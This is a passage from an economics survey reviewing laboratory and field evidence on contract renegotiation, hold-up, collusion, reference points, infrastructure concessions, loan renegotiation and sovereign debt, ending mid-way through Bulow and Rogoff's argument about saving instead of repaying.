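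Collusion was highest in the group with a second chat, where theory predicted none. In Cooper and Kühn's statistical model, adding the second chat would raise a 60 per cent chance of choosing the high price to about 80 per cent. Their appendix shows that the gap between the groups was small and statistically insignificant in the first two rounds with chat and widest in rounds 17 and 18, when collusion in the group with one chat was near its lowest. Two of the three sessions with a second chat ran out of time, so that group's results for the last two rounds come from a single session.

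### Reproach as a punishment

When players could chat only before the game, 14.1 per cent of their conversations contained an explicit threat to answer cheating with the low price. Receiving such a threat reduced the probability of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points. When players could also chat between periods, the share of conversations with such a threat fell to 1.7 per cent, as one would expect if players knew that they would not want to carry out the punishment.

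Players often forgave cheating. After one player had cheated, someone proposed the high price in 89 per cent of the conversations, and 64 per cent of the pairs who discussed it then both chose it. Players who had been cheated chose the high price 65 per cent of the time when they could talk again, compared with 45 per cent when they could not. Most people kept their agreements, even though by rounds 15 and 16 players who cheated on an agreement earned an average of 35 points more than those who kept it.

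Cooper and Kühn found a possible explanation in what the cheated players wrote. Of these players, 73 per cent reproached their partner, often with obscenities. One wrote "you are a bad person," and another, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Almost half of the conversations after cheating included an apology. Cooper and Kühn argue that people kept their agreements to avoid being told off, so reproach took the place of monetary punishment. As with the penance in the prisoner's dilemma, the victim loses nothing by delivering the punishment, because a victim can insult the cheat and still agree to the high price.

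The evidence that people feared reproach is indirect. Of the 76 players, 56 were never reproached, and they cheated on only 2 per cent of their agreements. The other 20 cheated on 49 per cent, and on 52 per cent after being reproached. Reproaches therefore did not make the people who received them more honest, and the honest majority might have been honest anyway. Cooper and Kühn point out that these honest players were quick to reproach others, which suggests they thought a reproach would hurt. Vague threats, which did not name a price, also reduced cheating by about 25 percentage points when players could talk again, but had no clear effect when they could not. Players may have understood them as warnings of an angry message. However, such threats appeared in only 6.5 per cent of conversations.

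### Why the two experiments differ

Andersson and Wengström's players had a limited set of messages, so they could not reprimand each other. Cooper and Kühn think this may explain why renegotiation reduced cooperation in that experiment but increased it in the other, where players could chat freely. They tested the idea with a follow-up in which players chose from a menu of messages both before the game and between periods. Adding the second menu neither increased nor decreased collusion. This supports their explanation for why free chat helped, but does not reproduce the harm that Andersson and Wengström found. Collusion was already collapsing among players who had only the first menu, so renegotiation could not reduce it much further.

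Menus also led people to make threats too weak to deter cheating. Players who could use a menu to propose second-period prices threatened punishment more often than those who could chat freely. But 90 per cent of their threats named the medium price, which would leave a cheater with 204 points, more than the 180 from honesty. In free chat, every explicit threat named the low price. Menus let experimenters control exactly what people can say, but they may also change how people think about the game.

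*Communication and Cooperation* (Cooper and Kühn, 2016), a later study at Florida State University, tested whether the menus had failed because players had only one chance to agree. Players took turns sending messages, once or twice each. More pairs reached agreements, but collusion did not increase, because the agreements rarely included a punishment. In 1,140 games, only 17 pairs agreed that their second-period prices would depend on what happened in the first period. Players often punished cheats anyway, but they didn't see the value of warning them.

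Cooper and Kühn also repeated four of their original five treatments in Florida and found the same ranking. They left out the treatment with chat between periods because nearly everyone there who could chat before the game already colluded, so a second chat could not have raised collusion much. The finding that renegotiation helps therefore depends on 76 students at one university. The Florida students were more cooperative in general, for reasons Cooper and Kühn could not explain, so how much a second chat adds may depend heavily on who is playing.

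### Doubt and forgiveness in longer games

Even people who have agreed to cooperate may not fully trust each other. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, includes this doubt in the condition for cooperation in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player either defects from the start or cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let p be the probability that a player assigns to the other having chosen to cooperate. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting while the other cooperates, and S for cooperating while the other defects. Cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least

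[p(T − R − P + S) + P − S] / [p(T − 2P + S) + P − S].

The table shows how patient the two warehouse firms must be to cooperate, and how this changes if the victim of a theft earns nothing instead of 10.

| Probability that the other firm will cooperate | Victim earns 10 | Victim earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 per cent | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 50 per cent | 0.67 | 0.75 |

In Andres's experiments, people cooperated more when they could talk beforehand, but the victim's payoff affected cooperation either way. If an agreement removed all doubt, that payoff would not matter, so agreements seem to reduce doubt without removing it. Andres proposes using a probability of about 90 per cent for players who can talk beforehand and 50 per cent for those who cannot. The experiments do not test renegotiation, because the players talk before they choose their strategies. The model's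 punishment, permanent mutual defection, would also fail the weak test (WRP).

Andres reports that Boczoń and colleagues (2023) found a related result: the benefits of communication fade when defection is the only equilibrium. This suggests that goodwill alone is usually not enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and Kühn's result is then more puzzling, because collusion is not an equilibrium in their game if players always forgive. Their players probably had another reason to keep their agreements, and fear of reproach is a plausible one.

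Talking after a defection can also help when players are unsure what happened. If actions sometimes go wrong, a player who meant to cooperate may appear to have cheated, and punishing every apparent cheat would needlessly end a lot of cooperation. In experiments with such errors, players who could send messages became less likely to deceive their partners as a game went on, and more likely to admit that they had defected. Honest messages can let the victim forgive accidents and still punish deliberate defections. Andres cites another experiment on noisy repeated games, Dvorak and Fehrler's *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (2024), as evidence that communication reduces players' uncertainty about each other.

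### From two periods to an endless relationship

Cooper and Kühn based the second period of their game on an infinitely repeated version of the first, with a discount factor of two thirds. They did not have participants play a game with no fixed end because the prediction would then depend on which definition of renegotiation-proofness they used, and participants would have far more strategies to discuss. When they later tried a three-period version without chat between the periods, cooperation rates were similar.

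The two-period game leaves out the kind of punishment that can survive renegotiation. In the infinite version, a cheat could accept punishment by charging the high price while the victim charged the medium one. The victim would then earn 114 per period instead of the usual 60, and the cheat could get at most 54 by resisting. This meets Farrell and Maskin's condition, so sufficiently patient players could collude at the high price even if they were free to renegotiate. The two-period game is therefore a good test of whether people will carry out a punishment that hurts them both, but it does not show whether renegotiation would destroy cooperation in a long relationship, where the theory often allows cooperation to survive.

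The students also had little at stake. Cheating on a partner who kept the agreement brought in 54 points, or about 42 cents, so even a mild dislike of being insulted could have outweighed it. The two periods were only minutes apart, so the experiment provides little evidence about patience. And because the students changed partners after every game, they could not learn whether someone they had forgiven would cheat them again. In a longer relationship, angry words might no longer deter a partner whom the victim kept forgiving.

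Cooper and Kühn doubt that their result would carry over directly to companies. Managers usually decide in groups, may feel more loyalty to their colleagues than to a rival firm, and may not think it wrong to break a price-fixing agreement. Cheats who seem not to mind reproach may also be more common in some businesses than among the students who could chat between periods, of whom they made up about a quarter.

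## Laboratory experiments on contracts, pricing and effort

Cooper and Kühn's students could only scold a partner who had cheated them. In experiments on contracts, people can also turn down a profitable deal or deliberately do a bad job. Many do so when they feel unfairly treated, even though it costs them money. Standard theory assumes they would not, so it often overstates what a party can gain by reopening an agreement.

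### Option contracts that work despite renegotiation

Most laboratory experiments confirm that people invest too little when a partner can hold them up, but they still invest something. Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2009), in *Incentive Compatible Contracts?*, turned the hold-up problem into a simple prisoner's dilemma and found that some people cooperate if others do. To judge a contract, experimenters therefore have to compare investment under it with what people would invest without one.

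Hoppe and Schmitz tested option contracts in an experiment with 960 participants, focusing on investments that directly benefit the other party. In theory, an option contract cannot protect these investments, because the buyer can let the option lapse and bargain for a lower price. Yet option contracts significantly increased investment, even when participants could renegotiate.

Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract may have shaped what people felt entitled to. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015), describe how this could protect the investor. Buyers often did not try to lower the price, because they expected many sellers to refuse anything below the option price, even at a loss. A buyer who lets the option lapse then risks losing the product.

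### Fixed prices and price ranges

The same three researchers had already tested Hart and Moore's idea that contracts serve as reference points. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2008) had 136 students in Zurich trade a product worth 140 to the buyer, or 100 if the seller made it badly. The seller's cost was 20 with a probability of 80 per cent, and 80 otherwise. Before anyone knew the cost, the buyer chose between a contract with a fixed price and one with a price range, from which the buyer would later pick a price. Two sellers then competed in an auction that started at 35 and determined the fixed price or the bottom of the range.

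If the cost turned out to be high, the fixed price was too low for trade, and buyer and seller got 10 each. Sellers who traded could shade by spending an extra 5 to do the job badly. Sellers who cared only about money would never shade, so buyers could always pay the minimum. Buyers would then expect to earn 93 with a price range and 86 with a fixed price, so they would choose the range.

Buyers earned more with a fixed price. When the cost was low, they paid about 41 under fixed-price contracts, and sellers shaded in 6 per cent of cases. Buyers with a price range paid 51 on average, but sellers shaded in 25 per cent of cases. Fehr and colleagues think that competition made the fixed price seem legitimate, while the range let sellers hope for a high price and resent a low one.

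The 2015 study added two conditions and raised the number of participants to 692. In one, buyers who chose a range could announce the prices they planned to pay, without being bound by them. In the other, buyers could replace either kind of contract after learning the cost. The table gives shading rates when the cost was low, and buyers' average profits at both cost levels.

| Condition | Shading, fixed price | Shading, price range | Buyer's profit, fixed price | Buyer's profit, price range |
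|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 6% | 23% | 78.8 | 72.1 |
| Buyer may announce prices | 4% | 12% | 81.8 | 77.8 |
| Buyer may replace the contract | 6% | 13% | 85.4 | 80.8 |

Announcements reduced resentment but did not remove it. Free conversation worked better in other researchers' experiments. Fehr and colleagues report that price ranges clearly did better than fixed prices when Brandts, Charness and Ellman (2013) let buyers and sellers chat throughout the trading phase. However, sellers in that experiment did not have to compete for the contract.

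In the last condition, the buyer did not need the seller's consent, so replacing the contract was closer to reneging than to renegotiation. Sellers nevertheless accepted the fixed price as readily as before. When the cost was high, buyers set a new price that made trade possible in 80 per cent of fixed-price contracts, and sellers shaded in only 15 per cent of these cases. But when buyers pushed the price below the agreed level, sellers shaded more than half the time.

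Such price cuts were rare, affecting 4 per cent of fixed-price contracts when the cost was low. This is weak evidence of buyers' restraint, because the auction had already brought the average fixed price down to 38 and buyers could not go below 35. The sellers' reaction is more informative, and suggests that parties may do better to sign a simple contract and change it when both would gain than to write the flexibility in from the start. In standard theory, by contrast, they cannot lose by putting all foreseeable changes into the original contract.

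### Mechanisms that depend on other people's reasoning

Maskin's mechanisms use challenges and fines to make people report what they know. Erlei and Roß (2014), in *Bounded Rationality as an Essential Ingredient of the Holdup Problem*, tested a simplified version with 40 students. A seller could spend 30 to raise the product's value to the buyer from 50 to 100, and the buyer could spend 15 to reduce the seller's cost from 30 to 10. The buyer then reported the value and the seller reported the cost, and these reports determined the price. Either could challenge the other's report.

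A buyer whose report was challenged paid the seller 60 and then chose whether to buy the product for 60. The buyer should accept only if the product was worth 100. If the buyer's choice confirmed the original report, the seller had to pay the experimenters 120. Challenges to the seller's report worked in a similar way. In theory, neither the buyer nor the seller would lie or make a false challenge, both would invest, and together they would earn 245.

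Players followed this path in only 17 of 200 games. About a third of reports were false, and sellers invested less than half the time. Another 40 students played a simpler game in which one party bought the other's firm and only the new owner could then invest.

| | Combined earnings |
|---|---|
| Maskin's mechanism, in theory | 245 |
| Merger, in theory | 240 |
| Merger, in the experiment | 231 |
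| Trade without investment or challenges, calculated | 220 |
| Maskin's mechanism, in the experiment | 186 |

The mechanism failed because players could not rely on the final test. About 40 per cent of challenged buyers whose product was worth 50 bought it for 60, at a loss. At that rate, a seller who challenged an honest report of 50 could expect to do about as well as one who accepted it, although the challenge was supposed to leave the seller with a net fine of 60. Honest buyers therefore had good reason to fear a challenge, and investors could not count on being paid for their investments.

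Erlei and Roß explain the results with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, and allow for the mistakes of others. The model predicts that the mechanism will do worse than no investment. The model fits better partly because they estimated a parameter from the same data, and it underestimates how often owners invested after a merger. Still, the players had only two options at each step and could not renegotiate after a challenge, so real parties would face a harder task.

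In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) found similar problems with Moore and Repullo's mechanism. A substantial number of participants lied even when both sides knew the product's value for certain. Many of them doubted that their partners would respond rationally, and someone with such doubts may lie simply to earn more.

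People may also want revenge. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines led people to retaliate against those who had legitimately challenged them. In Erlei and Roß's game, for example, a buyer caught lying about a product worth 100 could refuse to buy it for 60, which would cost the buyer 40 but make the honest challenger pay 120. About a quarter of challenged buyers with such a product refused, though some may have done so by mistake. The distinction matters for design because practice might reduce mistakes, but larger fines could provoke more revenge. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening took retaliation into account when they designed a different mechanism, which achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency.

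### Why sellers in the laboratory resisted Coase's logic

Early experiments mostly contradicted the Coase conjecture. *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2017) describes an experiment by Reynolds (2000) in which sellers set prices for one, two or six rounds. Opening prices rose with the number of rounds, when according to the conjecture they should have fallen. Reynolds doubted that any experiment would produce results consistent with the conjecture. In two experiments from 1995, opening prices were even higher than a seller with full commitment should charge.

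Cason and Sharma (2001) found partial support for Coase's argument. Each of their sellers faced two buyers, and after each round the game continued with a fixed probability. In one version, the seller knew that one buyer had a high value and the other a low one. In the other, there was a small chance that both had the same value. Under Coase's argument, a higher chance of continuing should lower opening prices only in the uncertain version, but prices fell only in the version without uncertainty. Cason and Sharma had expected participants to treat both versions as uncertain, which could explain that fall but not why prices in the uncertain version did not respond.

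Fanning and Kloosterman suspected that concerns about fairness had distorted the earlier results. Sellers may refuse to cut the price because they hate selling cheaply to a buyer who secretly values the good highly. Even sellers who care only about money can gain by imitating this refusal. They therefore designed a game, published in a journal article in 2022, in which concern for fairness was itself the hidden information.

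A proposer offered a responder some of 100 chips. If the responder refused, the chips lost 5 per cent of their value and the proposer made another offer, with no limit on the number of rounds. Some responders insist on an equal share. A proposer whose low offer is refused should suspect that the responder is one of them, and offer more. Selfish responders can foresee this and refuse low offers too, just as buyers with high values wait for a lower price. Patient players should therefore agree on an equal split almost immediately, even if few of them care about fairness.

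The 236 students at the University of Virginia played either this game or an ultimatum game, in which the proposer made only one offer. The test was clearest when each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so that an equal split of the money gave the responder 75 chips. The table shows averages for the last five of ten games in this version.

| | One offer | Unlimited offers |
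|---|---|---|
| First offer, in chips | 55 | 70 |
| Fewest chips the responder would accept at first | 36 | 72 |
| Proposer's payoff | 100 | 72 |
| Responder's payoff | 47 | 71 |

With unlimited offers, 76 per cent of agreements gave the responder exactly 75 chips, an equal split. The chance to make further offers seems to explain this, because proposers offered much less in the ultimatum game, where an equal split was just as obvious a choice. Players needed some experience first, as proposers offered an average of only 47 chips in the first game with unlimited offers. Many responders also held out for slightly more than a careful calculation would justify, so they may have followed a rule of thumb.

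The experiment is strong evidence that people can understand and exploit a bargainer's inability to stop making better offers. It is weaker evidence about durable-goods markets, because the proposers did not face buyers with hidden values. Earlier sellers who did face such buyers had refused to lower their prices.

### Hiding ability from an employer

In experiments on the ratchet effect, people also conceal information that others would use against them. Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu (1999), in *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, had Chinese students and managers play a game between firms and central planners. A productive firm could earn more immediately by producing a lot, but the planner could then give it a harder target. Many productive firms revealed their productivity at first, and players learned to hold back output only with experience.

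In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects when a worker and a firm had no alternative partners. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether it favoured firms or workers. When firms compete for workers, an employer who learns that a worker is able cannot easily worsen the terms, because the worker can leave. The theoretical result that people reveal almost nothing therefore applies best to relationships that are hard to leave, such as a utility's with its regulator.

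### Fairness and prior agreement

A desire for equal payoffs explains why some of Fanning and Kloosterman's responders would refuse a small share, but not why sellers in Zurich shaded less under fixed prices than under price ranges, even though fixed prices gave them less of the gains. The sellers may have been reacting to the buyer's choice of contract. In *To Choose or Not to Choose*, Erlei and Reinhold (2012) reran the experiment and added a version in which the experimenters assigned the contracts. They found reference-point effects in both versions, but sellers' shading differed substantially from the original results.

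Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, isolated the effect of having a contract. In their Munich experiment, a buyer and a seller agreed on a price for delivery on Wednesday. If another day turned out to be better, the product was worth 100 on that day and only 50 on Wednesday. The seller could then offer to change the day for a higher price, and if the buyer refused, the original contract applied. Other pairs had no contract but bargained over the same gains, with the same payoffs if they failed to agree.

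A selfish seller should demand almost the whole gain of 50, with or without a contract. Sellers with a contract asked for an average of 14.9 more than the original price, while those without one asked for 27.0 more. Buyers with a contract were also more likely to reject a given increase. Since the possible payoffs were identical, neither self-interest nor a preference for equal outcomes can explain the difference. The agreement seems to have limited what people thought they could reasonably demand.

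That limit was weaker when sellers had to compete for the original contract. Competition cut the average starting price from 64.3 to 24.8, and sellers later asked for an extra 35.6 to change the day. They still asked for less than sellers in the same position without a contract, but the difference was no larger than before. This counts against Hart and Moore's view that competition makes a contract a stronger reference point. The stakes were also small, since the 12-point difference between 14.9 and 27.0 was worth about 18 euro cents.

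People follow the theory most closely when it predicts that they will wait for a better offer or hide their ability, although they often need practice. They depart from it by honouring an agreed price they could profitably reopen, or by paying to punish someone who reopens it. Fairness can explain both departures only if it includes respect for prior agreements and a willingness to retaliate, as well as a taste for equal shares. It is not needed to explain why workers hide their ability, and it does not explain well why buyers pay 60 for a product worth 50.

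## Field evidence from loans, concessions and supply contracts

Laboratory subjects often honoured a price that they could have reopened at a profit, but companies and their lenders, who have far more at stake, rewrite most of their long-term loans. In *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) followed 1,000 loan agreements signed by publicly listed US companies between 1996 and 2005. The average loan was for $450 million over 3.3 years. They searched the companies' later filings for the first change to the amount, interest margin or repayment date, ignoring changes that the original contract provided for, such as a higher rate after a credit downgrade.

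| Length of loan | Share renegotiated early |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 27% |
| 1 to 3 years | 73% |
| 3 to 5 years | 94% |
| Over 5 years | 98% |

These shares leave out 147 loans that were still running at the end of the study or whose borrowers had stopped filing. Even if none of those loans were changed, the parties renegotiated nearly three quarters of the loans of a year or more. The first change came after 538 days on average, less than halfway through the loan's planned life. It typically moved the repayment date by 2.1 years, the amount by $193 million and the margin by 0.64 percentage points, in either direction. Roberts, in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, later followed loans beyond the first change and found that the parties renegotiate a typical bank loan five times, or about every nine months.

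It is harder to tell whether all this rewriting does harm, because the new contract can look the same whether the parties are adapting to news or one is exploiting the other's dependence. Researchers also see only signed contracts. Someone who expects to be held up may sign nothing, so the most serious harm may be missing from the data.

Roberts and Sufi address the first problem by looking at what happened before each change. Fewer than 18 per cent of renegotiations were connected to a default or a breach of the loan's conditions. Borrowers whose assets had grown or whose debt burden had fallen were more likely to get extra credit and lower rates, while weak credit markets led to less credit and higher rates. The terms shift in favour of whichever side has gained better alternatives. This looks mostly like adaptation, although some of the same evidence would appear if lenders charged more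 because their borrowers had nowhere else to go.

The original contract also affects who gains from renegotiation. About 73 per cent of the loans tied the interest rate to a measure such as cash flow or credit rating. When cash flow falls, the rate rises automatically, so the borrower has to ask for relief and the lender can demand something in return. Roberts and Sufi compare this to the renegotiation design that Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey proposed.

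Roberts argues that companies accept very restrictive loans only because they expect to be able to renegotiate them. If so, under a ban on renegotiation, borrowers would lose some loans or lenders would have to relax their conditions. But researchers cannot tell from a sample of signed loans how many companies failed to get credit because lenders expected to have to make concessions later.

### Concessions that change soon after the auction

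Governments often grant a private firm the right to run a public service, such as a waterworks or toll road, for 15 to 30 years. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, Guasch (2004) studied more than 1,000 of these concessions, granted in Latin America and the Caribbean between 1985 and 2000. He counted as renegotiations only significant changes that the contract had not provided for. Later figures for the region's renegotiation rate, from International Transport Forum slides, are much higher. The Global Infrastructure Hub, an organisation set up by the G20, found a lower rate in a study covering several regions, but thought the true rate was higher because many projects had not been running for long.

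| | Latin America, 1985–2000 | Latin America, later figures | Several regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 30%, after 2.2 years | 68%, after 1.0 year | 33%, after 3.6 years |
| Transport | 55%, after 3.1 years | 78%, after 0.9 years | 42% |
| Water | 74%, after 1.6 years | 87%, after 0.8 years | – |
| Electricity | 10% | 41%, after 1.7 years | – |

The samples cover different mixes of projects, so the table is weak evidence of a trend. For example, Guasch's overall rate rises from 30 to 41.5 per cent when telecommunications is excluded, a sector where governments mostly sold the companies outright.

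The changes usually favoured the operators. Operators alone requested 61 per cent of the renegotiations, and governments alone requested 26 per cent. Operators got more time to make promised investments in 69 per cent of cases. Charges to users rose in 62 per cent of cases and fell in 19 per cent. Operators and governments both consented to the changes, but users had no say, so a renegotiation that benefits both parties can still be inefficient.

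Guasch suspects that many operators deliberately bid too low, expecting to improve the terms once their competitors had gone. The speed of the changes supports this, as does the fact that governments renegotiated 60 per cent of the concessions awarded to the bidder offering the lowest charges, but only 11 per cent of those awarded for the highest payment to the state. According to the World Bank, the construction company Odebrecht won contracts with very low bids and then renegotiated them, in a scandal that also involved bribes.

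Another of Guasch's comparisons is less convincing. Outside telecommunications, 46 per cent of competitively awarded concessions were renegotiated, compared with 8 per cent of those that governments negotiated directly with one firm. But most of the directly negotiated concessions were in energy, where renegotiation was rare. If the method of award made no difference and each sector had its usual rate, the figures would still be about 51 and 20 per cent. Direct negotiation may also let a firm get generous terms from the start, so that it has less to ask for later.

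Some changes had a better justification. Operators collected local currency but often owed dollars, so the devaluations in Mexico in 1994, Brazil in 1999 and Argentina in 2001 could ruin a sound project. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, a study of 307 water and transport projects, distinguishes in its theory between government-led changes that benefit both sides and those that only shift money from one to the other. It finds that having a regulator in place when the government awards the concession matters. In Guasch's sample, 17 per cent of concessions with a regulator changed, against 61 per cent of those without.

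### The cost of changing a road contract

Changing a contract can be expensive even when the change is justified. When California's transport department wants a road resurfaced, its engineers estimate how much of each material the job will need. Contractors bid a price per unit, and the lowest estimated total normally wins. If the crew then finds unstable ground, or needs far more asphalt than expected, the department and the contractor have to negotiate a new payment. This creates adaptation costs, which are the costs of disruption and dispute on top of the cost of the extra work itself. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated that these account for 7.5 to 14 per cent of the winning bid.

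They inferred these costs from the bids, assuming that experienced contractors foresee the changes. If a change were pure profit, competition would lead contractors to cut their bids by a dollar for every dollar they expected to receive from it. In a 2007 draft, Bajari and colleagues found that for certain changes, bids instead rose by about two dollars for every dollar of expected payment. The contractors evidently expected these changes to cost them much more than they would be paid, and passed the difference on to the state.

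Because difficult jobs might attract both higher bids and more changes, Bajari and colleagues also used differences between the state's engineers, who have some discretion over extra payments, and still found large costs. However, their estimate combines the costs of haggling and lawsuits with those of idle crews and rescheduled deliveries. Better planning could reduce all of these, but a ban on renegotiation would not prevent disruptions caused by unstable ground.

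### Precautions against hold-up

Companies that fear hold-up should sign longer contracts when their investments are more relationship-specific. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, found strong support for this in 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. But companies choose their investments and contracts together, so a utility that expected a long and friendly relationship might both build next to the mine and sign for decades. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, reduced this problem by using the 1990 amendment to the US Clean Air Act, which made some utilities less dependent on particular suppliers. The results again supported the theory. Both studies measure how companies protect themselves, but they cannot measure how many power plants were never built because no contract seemed safe enough.

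In *Contracting when enforcement is weak*, Iyer and Schoar staged hold-ups in a real market. They hired 46 business owners to order pens from 107 wholesalers in Chennai, India, where going to court was rarely practical. In 494 visits, the buyers ordered either plain pens, which the wholesaler could easily sell to someone else, or pens printed with a company's logo, which were worthless to anyone else. Iyer and Schoar assigned the type of pen at random, so differences between customers could not explain the results.

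Wholesalers asked for more money in advance for printed pens, but the average advance covered only about 40 per cent of their costs, and they added only the cost of printing to the price. Iyer and Schoar conclude that the advance served mainly to deter customers who did not expect to come back. In a later survey, wholesalers were much more worried about reneging than about renegotiation. Ninety-five per cent said that a main reason for the advance was to make sure the customer returned, and only 9 per cent had ever had a customer renegotiate the price.

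For 75 further orders, the buyer phoned on the day of delivery, claimed that a client had cancelled, and asked for a discount, starting at 30 per cent and going down to 5 per cent if the wholesaler refused. An hour later, the buyer called back and restored the original terms.

| | Plain pens | Printed pens |
|---|---|---|
| Average advance in the 494 visits | 12% of the price | 36% of the price |
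| Wholesalers who agreed to a discount | 13 of 40 | 21 of 35 |
| Average discount, counting refusals as zero | 1.3% | 4.1% |

As the theory of hold-up predicts, wholesalers conceded more often when they had nowhere else to sell the pens. But they conceded surprisingly little. Buyers of printed pens had paid an average of 23 per cent in advance, so a wholesaler who granted the full 30 per cent discount would still have collected another 47 per cent of the price for pens that were otherwise worthless. Of the 35 wholesalers, 14 refused any discount, and eight of them ended the call abruptly. They may have wanted to avoid a reputation for weakness, or they may have doubted the story, since some asked for proof that the client had cancelled.

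In *Ex Post (In) Efficient Negotiation and Breakdown of Trade*, Iyer and Schoar (2015) report that many renegotiations in their experiment that would have benefited both sides did not happen, because people feared seeming to take advantage. This fits Hart's suggestion that the prospect of resentment discourages people from reopening contracts. The experiment provides little evidence about deals that hold-up prevents altogether, because the buyers had instructions to complete the purchase at the best price they could get.

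### School targets that rise with success

The ratchet effect is also hard to observe outside the laboratory, because nobody records the effort that people hold back. Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, found a way to detect it in North Carolina's schools. From 1996–97, the state paid bonuses to the staff of schools whose pupils beat a target based on their earlier scores. A good result in grade five therefore raised the target for the same pupils in grade six. A school that ran to grade eight had to meet that higher target itself, but if a school ended at grade five, another school had to meet it.

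Macartney compared the two kinds of school before and after the bonuses began. He then compared the change in grade five with the change in grade four, to allow for other reasons the schools might have diverged. The bonuses raised grade-five scores by 4.7 to 5.9 per cent of a standard deviation more in schools that ended at grade five. This effect is substantial compared with earlier estimates of teachers' influence, which were 8 to 15 per cent of a standard deviation. Principals may have moved some of their better teachers between grades, but Macartney attributes more than half of the gap to effort.

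The state had fixed its formula in advance, so nobody renegotiated or broke a promise. The study is good evidence that people hold back when success will make their future targets harder. It does not test the claim in the theory of regulation that such targets arise because the authorities cannot commit to ignoring what they learn.

### How courts separate adaptation from extortion

Judges have to decide whether a particular change was opportunistic, often with less evidence than researchers have. In *Beatty*, Cardozo defended the freedom to change a contract, but that freedom does not extend to changes obtained by extortion. In an 1859 Vermont case that Holden and Malani describe, the owner of a canal boat refused to release a cargo of oats until the customer agreed to pay more for transport. The price of oats was falling, so the customer would have lost money by waiting.

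American courts traditionally decided such cases under the pre-existing duty rule. A promise is normally binding only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration, and doing what one already owes does not count. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), the case of the salmon fishermen, the appeal court held that the employer did not have to pay the increase because the men had offered no extra work in return. The trial court had reasoned that the employer would not have agreed if it had really been under duress.

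The rule is easy to apply, but it does not distinguish well between good and bad changes. It can block a fair price increase after an unforeseen difficulty, while a party with enough bargaining power can get around it by adding a trivial new duty. Courts had begun to make exceptions by 1941, when New Hampshire's highest court upheld a higher price for a contractor who unexpectedly struck rock while digging a cellar.

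Under modern American law, whether a change is enforceable depends more directly on the reason for it. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, no longer requires consideration for a modification but does require good faith. A seller who extorts a higher price without a legitimate commercial reason cannot enforce it. For other contracts, the second Restatement supports enforcing a change that is fair in view of circumstances the parties did not anticipate, if neither side has finished its part. Rhode Island's highest court took this approach in *Angel v. Murray* (1974), upholding extra pay for a refuse collector after unexpected growth in the number of homes substantially raised his costs.

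The new tests address a better question, but the facts can still be hard to establish. The Alaska fishermen complained about their nets. According to research by the law professor Debora Threedy, which Holden and Malani summarise, the employer had bought a new type of net that crews could reuse, while the men had learned that nets should last only one season. They may honestly have expected a poor catch. But they had also met other fishermen earning twice as much, and their catch that season turned out exceptionally large. The employer could buy fish from local Native American suppliers and shared its losses with other canneries, so it may have been less desperate than the appeal court believed. A modern court would still have to decide whether the nets were the real reason for the men's demand.

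## Theory and record of sovereign debt

For most of history, people who lent to foreign governments could not sue for repayment, because states were immune from suits in foreign courts. Governments also keep most of their assets at home, out of creditors' reach. Yet governments have repaid enough to make lending to them worthwhile. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, cite an estimate that American loans to national governments in the 1920s earned 4.6 per cent a year, compared with 4.1 per cent on US Treasury bonds, even though many foreign bonds of that period defaulted.

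### The threat of exclusion

In *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) suggest that governments repay because they will want to borrow again. Suppose a country with logarithmic utility over consumption and a discount factor of 0.9 has income that alternates between 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones. Competing lenders with the same discount factor will lend it 18 in a bad year if they expect to get 20 back in the next good year. The country then consumes 98 in bad years and 100 in good ones. If it defaults, it keeps the 20, but nobody ever lends to it again.

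In this example, the country will repay a loan of up to about 18, so that is its credit ceiling. If its income alternated between 130 and 70, the ceiling would be about 37. If it alternated between 110 and 90, the ceiling would be zero, because the country would lose too little from exclusion. When income is uncertain, however, more variability can also lower the ceiling, because a run of bad years makes default more tempting.

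Both sides would gain by dropping the threat. In the next bad year, the country would gladly pay slightly more than 20 for another loan of 18, and the lender would profit. Permanent exclusion therefore fails the weak test (WRP), as endless theft does in the warehouse. Exclusion is also hard to organise. Eaton and Gersovitz mention the trouble the United States had enforcing a credit embargo against Chile in the early 1970s.

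### Saving instead of repaying

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argue that exclusion from borrowing would not be enough even if every lender enforced it forever, because the country could save abroad instead. In the example, it could do this as follows:

1. The country waits for a good year, when its debt is at its peak of 20.
2. It defaults, deposits 18 in a foreign bank and spends the other 2. It therefore consumes 102 instead of 100.
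3. The deposit earns the same interest as the country used to pay, so it grows to 20 by the next bad year. The country withdraws it all and consumes 100, instead of the 98 it could have had with a loan.
4. In the next good year, it owes nothing and deposits 18 again.

The country is better off by 2 every year and never needs another loan. It defaults when its debt peaks because its savings must replace all its later borrowing. Since its debt would never have risen above that peak, the savings never run out. The same plan works for a loan of any size, so lenders who foresee it will not lend at all.

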